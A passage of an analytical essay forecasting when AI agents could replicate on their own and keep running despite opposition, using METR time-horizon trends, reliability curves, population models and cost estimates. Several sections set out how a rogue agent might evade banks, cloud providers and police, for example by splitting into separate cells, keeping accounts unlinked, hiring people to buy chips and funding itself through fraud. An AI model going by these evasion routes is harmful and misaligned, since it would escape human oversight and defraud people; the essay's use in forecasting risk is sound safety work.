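METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that this has begun. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's view that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

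If doubling the pace halves the doubling time, the 12-month wait in the earlier example becomes six months, or four to nine months over METR's interval. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the published measure of this acceleration uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than time horizons. A doubled pace on the index would halve the horizon's doubling time only if the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the index.

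METR's own estimates give some reason to doubt this simple conversion. For models since 2024, version 1.1 gave a doubling time of 89 days. Twice that pace would be a doubling every month and a half, but Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months in November. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, while the assessment included Anthropic's unreleased ones, and a line fitted through several years of models would show a recent acceleration only faintly. For now, though, a forecaster who assumes doublings every six or seven weeks is assuming faster growth than any measured trend in horizons.

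Mowshowitz says one can argue from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise constant growth rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The distinction affects the forecast because a single jump brings the date forward by the same number of months for any threshold beyond it, while a higher growth rate brings it forward more for more distant thresholds.

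Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The claim that AI was the main cause is particularly hard to assess because, according to Cotra, the reasons for it were redacted. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

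Cotra did work out what the finding would imply about Anthropic's researchers. AI progress depends on better algorithms as well as on more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

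research progress = √(labor × experimental computing power)

so labor has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing faster just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labor by about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

An extrapolation depends critically on whether the higher rate will stay constant or is the start of a feedback loop, in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The formula for the waiting time would then be useful only for the nearest thresholds, because d would no longer be constant.

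Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterward. He argues that extra labor doubling the pace, without a shortage of computing power preventing it, refutes the strongest claims that experiments are a bottleneck. A shortage could still slow progress later, which he had always considered more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so more research labor couldn't produce them until computing power grows. METR, however, saw no bottleneck ahead. Davidson also attributes part of the recent progress to reinforcement learning having made improvements easier to find, an effect that wouldn't necessarily keep reinforcing itself.

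### Limits on computing power and reinforcement learning

Between GPT-2 and early 2025, developers increased the computing power used to train their most impressive models at least 10,000-fold. Kwa and colleagues doubted that it could grow by many more orders of magnitude within five years. They expected this to slow horizon growth somewhat, though extra investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. Spending more on running models could also help for a while. In their experiments, more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, which left room to spend more on each task.

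*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) turns the worry about computing power into a forecast. In its model, horizon growth is proportional to growth in computing power:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The paper estimates the ratio from OpenAI's models, since OpenAI had the most data on both quantities. It then uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power up to 2030, and assumes growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after that. Growth rates here are exponential, so if the growth rate of computing power halves, the doubling time of the horizon doubles.

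A slowdown of this kind delays distant thresholds most. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months for a year and every eight months after that. A threshold three doublings away isn't delayed, but one that is eight doublings away takes 52 months to reach instead of 32. The slowdown also delays forecasts based on the 80% horizon more than those based on the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon is shorter and has more doublings left when the slowdown begins.

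I would be wary of the proportional rule itself.

The model assumes a fixed ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, but that ratio changes if AI takes over part of the research, which METR thinks has happened at Anthropic. The model is more useful for showing the effect of a compute shortage alone than for predicting a date.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for succeeding, could run into a limit sooner. Kwa and colleagues suggested that this training might explain the faster growth since 2024. They thought developers might keep finding gains faster than the old trend, or might have been making the easiest improvements, in which case growth would slow once those ran out. The researchers thought that training models to act as agents was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it.

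The argument for a slowdown is that as reinforcement learning takes up more of a developer's training compute, expanding it further requires a larger increase in the total. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the compute, a tenfold expansion increases the total by only 9%, but if it takes up half, the same expansion makes the total five and a half times as large. For this reason, some forecasters expected in early 2026 that growth would slow during the year and return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

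So far the evidence is against the forecasters who expected growth to return to a slower rate. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Cotra, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though with a very wide interval. Kinniment and colleagues' November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is also about half what those forecasters expected.

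However, that estimate doesn't rule out a slowdown in the last few months. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years and then every seven months for the next half year, a line fitted to evenly spaced models over the whole period would still give a doubling time of about 3.7 months. The acceleration at Anthropic up to October makes a recent slowdown there unlikely, and the forecast of a return in 2027 is still unresolved.

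Growth may also be slower on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if the difference persists, a forecast for work outside the benchmark needs a longer doubling time as well as a lower starting horizon.

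## What task length replication corresponds to

To turn a growth rate into a date, forecasters need to know the task length at which agents could replicate, and nobody has measured it. The nearest thing to a published figure is METR's November 2025 judgment that a 50% horizon of 20 hours was still too short for rogue replication. Forecasters can make a similar judgment, time a person on the longest part of the work that can't be split up, or find out which agents pass a direct test of replication and look up their horizons. Each method depends on a different assumption, and they could easily give dates years apart.

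### Why nobody has measured it

METR measures the length of a software task by timing people it pays to finish it. A bug fix is finished when the tests pass, but replication has no obvious end, because a copy that has run for a week still has to run the week after. An evaluator must therefore choose a period, and that choice can determine the answer. There is also no ordinary job to time. The closest human equivalent is someone who secretly runs a small hosting business while banks and police try to close it. Contractors could simulate this, but they couldn't lawfully commit the fraud involved, and they wouldn't face a real police investigation.

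The amount of work also depends on things outside the agent, such as whether its model's weights are public. If cloud providers start requiring a video call from new customers, a person can complete it in five minutes, but an agent may be unable to complete it at all. A threshold in hours is therefore valid only for a particular agent, set of defenses and definition of success.

### Judging that a horizon is too short

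METR reached its judgment by imagining longer tasks that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would probably fail, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it, or writing an efficient program for perfect play in a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. It expected rogue replication to require much more complex operations, which the agent would have to do reliably while fraud-prevention teams and law enforcement looked for it.

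Another of the examples, setting up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails, is itself part of replication. This is difficult for a very large model. Ten trillion parameters stored at four bits each take up 5 terabytes, and a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the weights alone would fill eight servers. If any of those servers fails, the agent stops unless it has built a way to recover. However, the example was hypothetical. METR had not built the task, and it warned that some versions might take less than 20 hours. An agent small enough to run on one machine could avoid most of the difficulty by keeping a spare machine.

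The method assumes that experts can imagine what an agent far beyond any they have used could do. The model METR was evaluating had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, about a seventh of the level METR was judging. Later results suggest that imagining such an agent's abilities is difficult. By early 2026, as Cotra notes, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had converted a very large game to run on a different system. These projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than one would have expected from the agents' measured horizons.

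METR's judgment also gives only a lower bound. It puts the threshold above 20 hours but gives no reason to choose 40 hours over 2,000. This was enough to rule out danger for the next six months, but it is much less useful now. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is roughly 40 hours, twice the level METR considered, although METR's 20 hours refers to a different task suite. Someone would have to make a new judgment about agents at this level.

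Anthropic's current policy doesn't provide a task length to use for replication either. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, defines a threshold for AI research by the pace of progress. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. A company can check this against its own records without deciding how many hours of work are dangerous, but there is no past rate of replication to use in the same way.

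### Timing the longest piece of the work

The second method starts from METR's rule that work doesn't count as one long task if many people could divide it among themselves. By that rule, installing a model on a thousand servers counts as one installation repeated a thousand times.

Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping an agent going for a year takes a person the following work:

- 25 hours to get the first copy running
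- 20 minutes a week to check the server
- an hour a month to pay bills and renew accounts
- 200 freelance jobs of three hours each to earn the money

The total is about 650 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work, but the longest piece takes 25 hours. A forecaster who used the total as the threshold would set it 26 times too high. That is 4.7 doublings, which would put the forecast date 17 months too late if task length doubles every 3.6 months, and 33 months too late if it doubles every seven months.

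A practical way to divide the work into separate tasks is to ask whether a stranger could take over halfway through with only a short note from the previous worker. A stranger could easily take over paying a bill, but might not be able to take over finding out why a group of servers crashes every few hours, because the next thing to try depends on everything that has already failed. The people being timed should be skilled newcomers, so that their times are comparable with those in METR's suite.

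This method assumes that the longest piece is the last one agents will master, which is doubtful when the pieces involve different skills. METR has found similar exponential growth in horizons for other kinds of work, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters therefore have to compare the length of each piece with the agent's horizon for that kind of work.

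An agent might have a horizon of 40 hours in software but only 15 minutes in arguing with bank staff. It would have a better than even chance of completing the 25-hour installation, but would probably fail at a two-hour dispute over a frozen account, which is three doublings beyond its horizon for that work. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the agent reaches even odds on the dispute in about 11 months. If it doubles every seven months, that takes 21 months. The date of replication then depends on the two-hour dispute, so it could not be predicted from METR's software chart.

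### Calibrating against agents that pass a test

The third method tests agents whose horizons are already known, so it needs no human timings of replication. An evaluator has each agent attempt a replication test many times and looks for the horizon at which agents start to pass. Suppose that in ten attempts each, an agent with a one-hour horizon never passes, one with a four-hour horizon passes three times, and one with a 16-hour horizon passes eight times. A logistic curve through the last two results, with horizons on a logarithmic scale, predicts very few passes for the weakest agent and reaches 50% at about seven hours, which would be the threshold for that test.

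The task length at which agents pass a laboratory replication test would be the threshold for replicating in the real world only if the test were equally hard. Laboratory tests usually leave out people trying to find the agent and shut it down, so this task length is more likely to be too low than too high.

Calibration also assumes that an agent's time horizon determines whether it passes a replication test. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so success on the test would rise with the time horizon even if the real cause were, say, better use of websites. Evaluators could check this by comparing agents with similar horizons from different developers. If some pass every time and others never do, the horizon is a poor predictor of success on the test.

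The method works best with weaker agents because their horizons are better known. If Claude Opus 4.6 were the weakest agent to pass a test, the wide interval Cotra reported for its horizon would leave the forecast date uncertain by 13 months, even with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

### How demanding replication is

All three methods depend on what a replicating agent has to do, which is disputed. Those who think replication is fairly easy say the work is mostly ordinary chores. Many people rent computers, sell services online and pay their bills on time. Running a large model takes more skill, but a decent software engineer can do it. Homes and data centers all over the world have powerful chips, and some sellers ask for very little identification. An agent that couldn't pass a seller's checks could pay a person to buy the chips or to pose as the founder of a start-up. On this view, the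 longest connected piece of work is probably an installation that takes a few days, which is short enough for agents with a horizon of a work week.

The opposing view accepts that each step is ordinary but expects somebody to be hunting the agent, which makes the steps depend on each other. Suppose an agent gives ten cloud providers the same phone number when it opens accounts. If one provider reports a fraud, investigators can find the other nine accounts. To prevent this, the agent has to plan its accounts, payments and network traffic together before opening the first account. After each shutdown, it has to work out which precaution failed, usually from very little evidence. This closely resembles the debugging that METR gives as its standard example of a long task. Avoiding detection also gets harder as the agent replicates, because more copies leave more traces.

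An agent could split its copies into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own accounts and habits, so that losing one doesn't expose the rest. Most tasks within a cell would then be short. But the agent would still have to make the cells different from one another, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same choices when they face the same problem. Much of the long task would therefore remain in designing the cells.

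Some hacker networks and insurgent groups have survived determined efforts to eliminate them, which is good evidence that hiding doesn't take superhuman ability. It is weaker evidence that hiding is a short task, since those groups consist of many people with years of experience, and plenty of similar groups were caught.

The browser and the compiler are a reason to think that agents could manage a long project of this kind before their measured horizons reach its length. But both came with clear specifications. An agent writing a compiler can run its tests thousands of times and correct whatever fails, while an agent in hiding may learn of a mistake only when its servers are shut down. It would also have to judge how cautious to be, and Faisal reports that no model met the bar on the tasks that relied heavily on judgment in METR's November 2026 update.

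The length of task that replication requires therefore depends largely on how hard anyone tries to stop the agent. If nobody does, replication seems to be a set of chores, and task length is probably no longer the main obstacle. If banks, cloud providers and police cooperate to stop it, the agent faces a connected project that could plausibly take a skilled person a month or a year, and there is little evidence to favor either estimate. The defenders' best target is also uncertain. Blocking payments for computing power may be easier than preventing the crimes that raise the money, but only if sellers in most countries cooperate.

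Evaluators may also have good reason to choose a low bar. An agent that can't rent a server and keep it paid for is unlikely to manage the expert hacking that more serious scenarios involve, so failing a low bar rules out a lot of danger. Passing it proves much less, so a low bar gives too early a date in a forecast of when a population of agents could survive opposition.

### What different thresholds imply for the date

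The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and applies the waiting-time formula to three possible thresholds. One of these, the work month, is a milestone that Kwa and colleagues proposed for software, not for replication. The doubling times are Kinniment and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 months and the seven months of the older long-run trend.

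The ranges in brackets show the results if the 40-hour figure is too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. This assumes that ErnestScribbler's figure for systematic error also applies to the newest measurements.

| Replication threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 0 | none (up to 4 months) | none (up to 8 months) |
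| Work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months (3–12) | 14 months (6–23) |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months (16–25) | 40 months (31–48) |

With the central figures, agents would reach a work-month threshold in mid-2027 at the faster rate and early 2028 at the slower one. They would reach a work-year threshold in mid-2028 or early 2030, respectively.

Doubling the threshold always adds one doubling time to the wait. At the faster rate, raising it from 167 hours to 334 moves the date by 3.6 months, and so does raising it from 2,000 hours to 4,000. If two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of ten, their dates differ by about a year at the faster rate and a little under two years at the slower one, so the choice of threshold matters less when growth is faster. For a work-year threshold, switching between the two growth rates moves the date by 19 months, more than the error in the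 starting horizon does.

The arithmetic treats every doubling as equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian showed that this is false for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. They recommend reading horizons alongside plots that show whether human time is still a valid measure of difficulty, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. Until someone checks this for tasks of several hundred hours, the bottom row of the table is much less certain than the middle one, and its ranges do not include this uncertainty.

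A threshold below 40 hours gives a negative wait. At 20 hours, log₂(20/40) is −1, so agents crossed the threshold one doubling ago, about four to seven months before November 2026. METR never proposed 20 hours as the point where replication becomes feasible, so crossing it doesn't show that agents can replicate. But it does mean that anyone who wants to rule out replication now needs a different argument from the one METR used in 2025.

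Someone who believes the threshold is 20 or 40 hours has to conclude that current agents can probably replicate already, and that they haven't done so on any scale because nobody has set them to it, they lack access to their weights, or they don't try. Researchers can test this belief by having current agents attempt replication, but not by extending the trend. If the agents keep failing, the forecaster could raise the threshold and get a new date from the same formula. That would be reasonable if the agents fail at the long, connected parts of the job. But if they fail at a ten-minute identity check, raising the threshold would hide the fact that task length was never the obstacle.

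## From even odds to continuous survival

The waiting times so far all use the 50% horizon, so they estimate the time until an agent has an even chance of completing one task of the threshold length. A replicating agent has to complete many tasks to keep running. How reliable it must be at each one depends on whether it can retry after a failure and how many copies are running.

### A half-life for agents

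Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for converting one success rate into another. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a human would take. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

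p = 2^(−t/h)

The agent's chance of success halves each time the task length increases by the horizon h, from 50% at h to 25% at 2h and 12.5% at 3h. Ord calls h the agent's half-life because radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern. Like any horizon, h is measured by the time humans take to do the task.

Ord explains this by treating a long task as many subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with an even chance of completing each day's work would then have only one chance in four of completing two days' work. The explanation also implies that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, since otherwise an early mistake wouldn't make the whole task fail.

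Under this rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The 99% horizon would take 6.1 doublings to reach today's 50% horizon, which is 22 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 43 months if each takes seven.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a different explanation that fits the results about as well. It treats a task's length like a chess rating, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the odds of winning. In this model, a longer task is like a higher-rated opponent, and the agent is more likely to fail because the task is harder, not because there is more time to make a mistake.

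The two explanations have different implications for replication. If agents fail at longer tasks because errors accumulate, a year of easy chores is risky, since every chore is another chance to fail. If they fail because longer tasks tend to be harder, an agent that can do a chore easily at the start of the year will probably still be able to do it easily at the end.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

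Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's rule. When k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute as it gets further into the task. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas agents keep making random errors. Stronger models had a lower chance of failing in any given minute overall, but that chance didn't fall any faster during a task.

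This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The table below uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to show how much the choice of curve matters. METR measured a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for this model. The constant-hazard row uses only the 50% horizon. The other two curves pass through both horizons, which requires a k of 0.67 for the Weibull.

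| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 0.6% |
| METR's logistic curve | 30 minutes | 36 seconds | 16% |
| Weibull, falling hazard | 30 minutes | 18 seconds | 7% |

The constant hazard gives the highest success rates on short tasks and by far the lowest on long ones. Its 80% horizon is too long, although it falls within METR's wide interval of 9 to 80 minutes. For replication, the last column could matter more than the 99% horizon. If an agent could make unlimited, independent attempts at a 20-hour job, it would need about 170 on average to succeed under the constant hazard and about six under the logistic curve.

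However, the hazard can appear to fall across a suite of tasks even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Over the first hour of task length, average success drops from 100% to 58%, a loss of 42%. Over the second hour it drops from 58% to 45%, a loss of only 23% of what remained. The loss shrinks because the agent has already failed most of the tasks with the short half-life.

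Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it undermines the whole inference. The hazard within each task could be falling, constant or even rising, no matter how precisely METR measures a curve like Hamilton's.

Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of each agent on the same task. Under a constant hazard, passing a task twice is as hard as passing one task of twice the length, because the agent faces the same risk per minute for the same total time. If the hazard falls during a task, the second half of the long task is less risky than a fresh start, so passing twice is harder. Zhao found no model for which passing twice was clearly harder. It was clearly easier for the five strongest models tested on version 1.0 of the suite, which suggests a rising hazard, as one would expect if errors compound.

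The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. On version 1.1, it disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed people on. It also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length, but long tasks may be harder for agents than their human times suggest. Settling the question would require experiments that run the same task at several lengths. Until someone does them, a forecaster has no good reason to assume that an agent's risk of failure falls once it has survived the early stages of a long project.

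### Why there is no measured 99% horizon

The 99% horizons in the table differ by a factor of eight, but this understates the uncertainty. If the 50% horizon stays at 162 minutes and the 80% horizon varies across METR's interval, the logistic curve's 99% horizon ranges from under a second to almost 16 minutes. The Weibull and logistic figures are close only because both curves pass through the same two points. When each curve is fitted to all the results, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one, and he calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

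METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and people's completion times harder to measure reliably. Broken tasks would also distort the results more, since a single one in a set of 50 limits a perfect agent to 98%. The later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) rules out confident measurement even at 95%.

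Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. He estimated that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably unrelated ones, compared with the 228 in METR's suite.

An agent may not have a 99% horizon at all. One of the curves that Barry tried for METR caps the success rate at 99.5%, however short the task. He based this cap loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If an agent's cap were 98.5%, no task would be short enough for it to succeed 99% of the time.

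These figures make the error in forecast dates look larger than it is. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has. In the later version of the paper, the 80% horizon doubles every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If METR is right, a factor of 20 in the 99% horizon is 4.3 doublings, which moves a date by 16 months at the faster growth rate and 30 months at the slower one. That error is still large, but it matters only if replication needs 99% reliability.

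### When trying again is enough

All the rates and prices in the examples from here on are invented, unless a source is named.

An agent with even odds that can try five times, at no cost and with a fresh chance each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Real failures can have consequences. A rejected payment might lead a cloud provider to close the account, for example. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and r the chance that a failed attempt ends the effort. With unlimited tries, the overall chance of success is

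P = p / (p + r(1 − p))

With even odds on each attempt and a 20% chance that each failure is fatal, the agent's chance of eventually succeeding, P, is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. To raise P to 99%, the agent would need to succeed on about 95% of its attempts. If only one failure in a hundred were fatal, even odds would be enough. How reliable an agent must be therefore depends at least as much on what happens after a failure as on the length of the task. An agent that fails to install software on a rented server can wipe the server and start over, but it can't recover as easily from a failed attempt to open a bank account with false documents.

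These calculations overstate how much retries help, since an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never passed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, five tries would give it a 66% chance of success on a task near its horizon, instead of the 97% expected if tries were independent. Unlimited tries would raise that chance to only 67%.

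Trying a different model could help more than trying the same one again. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR imagined a composite agent that matches whichever real agent did best on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warns that this is much too high, because the method picks the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results. A replicating agent would also need to tell which attempt had worked, which is easy if it only has to check that a server responds but hard if it has to judge whether a new account looks suspicious.

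The same tendency to repeat results makes routine work safer, because an agent that can do a task one week can usually do it the next. The three curves in the table put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's chance of success on a 20-minute task, such as the weekly server check in the earlier example, between 84% and 92%. Even at 92%, the agent would have only about a 1% chance of lasting a year if each week's result were independent and any failure were fatal.

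According to Zhao, a preprint by Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successful runs in a row instead of one shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, less than the factor of four expected under a constant hazard. Missing one server check also rarely destroys anything, so the chance of lasting a year could be far higher than 1%.

### How a population outlives its members

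The fate of one copy matters less once there are others. Biologists use a birth-and-death model for this kind of problem. If each running instance makes b new copies a month on average and shuts down for good at a monthly rate d, the population grows on average only if b is larger than d.

Take b = 0.5 and d = 0.4. The average population then grows by about 10% a month, but a single founder is still likely to leave no lasting line. To find the chance q that its line dies out, consider what happens first. With probability 0.4/0.9 the founder shuts down before making a copy. With probability 0.5/0.9 it makes a copy first, and then there are two lines that both have to die out, which happens with probability q². So

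q = 4/9 + (5/9)q²

The solutions are 1 and 0.8, and the smaller one is correct when b exceeds d. In general, q = d/b. A single founder's line therefore has an 80% chance of dying out, usually early. The lines of ten independent founders all die out with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. For the same reason, a line that has reached 20 running instances has about a 1% chance of dying out.

Reliability affects both rates in this model. If each instance attempts one copy a month and half the attempts work, b is 0.5, so even odds are enough for growth if d is below 0.5. Suppose d is 0.4. At 40% reliability, the population would break even on average and eventually die out. Raising reliability from 50% to 99% would cut the chance that a founder's line dies out from 80% to 40%. Halving the shutdown rate instead would have the same effect.

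If an instance must complete one chore a week and any failure shuts it down, 99% reliability adds only 0.04 to its monthly shutdown rate d, but 90% reliability adds 0.46, which alone nearly cancels the copying rate of 0.5. High reliability therefore matters most for frequent chores where a mistake shuts the instance down. It can be much lower for rare, difficult jobs that the agent can repeat, such as installing a new copy.

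The figure of 0.11 for ten founders assumes that they fail independently, but copies of one model probably wouldn't. They share blind spots, and may also share a cloud provider, a payment method or a security flaw in their scaffold. If there is a 30% chance that one discovery leads to a coordinated takedown of all ten, the chance that every line dies out rises from 11% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11, or about 38%. Adding more founders would lower that chance, but not below 30%.

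Shared shocks can also make the average misleading. If a population grows fivefold in half of all years, and a takedown leaves only a tenth of it in the other half, the average multiplier is 2.55 a year. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the population by 5 × 0.1, so it halves over a typical pair of years. A few very lucky populations account for the growth in the average, while nearly all the others disappear. When shocks hit every copy at once, a copying rate above the average loss rate is not enough for survival.

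### Whether a copy can pay its way

A copy that can't pay for its computing power will shut down however reliable it is. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) expresses this as a break-even condition. Over some period, such as a week,

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The last term means that the reliability an agent needs depends on what it earns and spends. Suppose an instance has fixed costs of $2,000 a month and takes small jobs that cost $10 to attempt and pay $100 if it succeeds. With a 50% success rate, it makes $40 per attempt on average, so it needs 50 attempts a month to break even. At 80%, it needs 29. At 10%, it makes nothing on average and can't cover its fixed costs however many jobs it takes. If it also spends $1,000 a month trying to install a copy, it needs 75 attempts at a 50% success rate. In this example, an agent can cover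 its costs with a success rate far below 99%, provided there is plenty of work and customers keep hiring an agent that fails half the time.

The evidence on costs is fairly favorable to agents, at least on short tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' experiments, most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would, so an agent could fail several times per success and still cost less than the expert. But these figures cover only running the model on benchmark tasks, not finding customers or keeping a server on between jobs.

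An agent living on honest work would probably do better with many small jobs than with larger ones, and small jobs are also cheaper to retry. METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than the agent. The calculation includes model use, computing power for experiments and human labor. METR illustrated it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project where volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. According to The Decoder, the idea builds on a pattern in METR's earlier tests, where agents often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew.

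Longer horizons won't necessarily make an agent more profitable. Ord points out that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their horizons, they become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks. For example, suppose the agent's cost per task triples each time the horizon doubles, while a person's cost only doubles. An agent that costs a tenth as much as a person would then cost about half as much after four doublings. A forecast based on task length alone would miss both this and the opposite case, in which a model that was once the best becomes cheap enough to run on stolen or rented hardware.

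Estimates of what agents could earn are more speculative. METR (2024) concluded that even fairly weak agents could find significant revenue in many areas, though it had initially thought that agents might struggle to raise enough money to expand. Its example is business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company's staff into sending them money. A 5% share of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the invented cost of $2,000 a month per instance, $200 million a year would keep about 8,000 instances running.

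That figure is the income available from a 5% share, which METR assumed for illustration. An agent would have to win that share from experienced criminals. Income per copy would also fall as the population grew, because thousands of copies would compete for the same victims or freelance jobs. In the birth-and-death model, this would lower b, and growth would stop at the population size where b equals d.

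An agent also needs somewhere to run, however much money it has. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that a well-funded agent can still depend on one host, or on one account that requires proof of identity. Anyone who shuts down that host or account can disable the agent.

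## From benchmark tasks to a hostile world

A replicating agent would depend on cloud hosts, banks and customers, and METR's tasks involve none of them. Forecasting replication therefore requires estimating how much shorter an agent's horizon is when it deals with people, can't easily tell whether it is succeeding, and faces opponents. Measurements on less tidy work suggest it could be anywhere from a few times to a hundred times shorter. How much this changes the forecast depends heavily on whether the gap stays the same as agents improve.

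### What the tasks leave out

Suppose an agent repairs websites to pay for its server. A customer asks it to make an online shop feel more modern, a request it could interpret in many ways. The agent changes the design and gets paid. Three weeks later, the customer complains that the new checkout page loses orders. By then the agent has installed the same page for forty other shops and overwritten the only record of the missing orders. The payment company freezes the agent's account while it investigates the complaints.

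Very little of this can happen in METR's original suite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tasks involves cooperating or competing with people or other agents, and that very few punish a single mistake. Few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. An agent that misunderstands a task fails that attempt and starts the next one with a clean copy.

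Kwa and colleagues also had contractors read agents' attempts at five groups of tasks, and noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every test of it counted against the agent. Agents were also slow to look for information. In one task they had a manual for some software, but typically guessed how the software worked and opened the manual only after an error.

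Those models date from early 2025 or before, and such habits can change quickly, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that any particular weakness will last. In a sample of failed runs, repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but 2 of o1's 32. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's, perhaps because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

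### How much messiness lowers success

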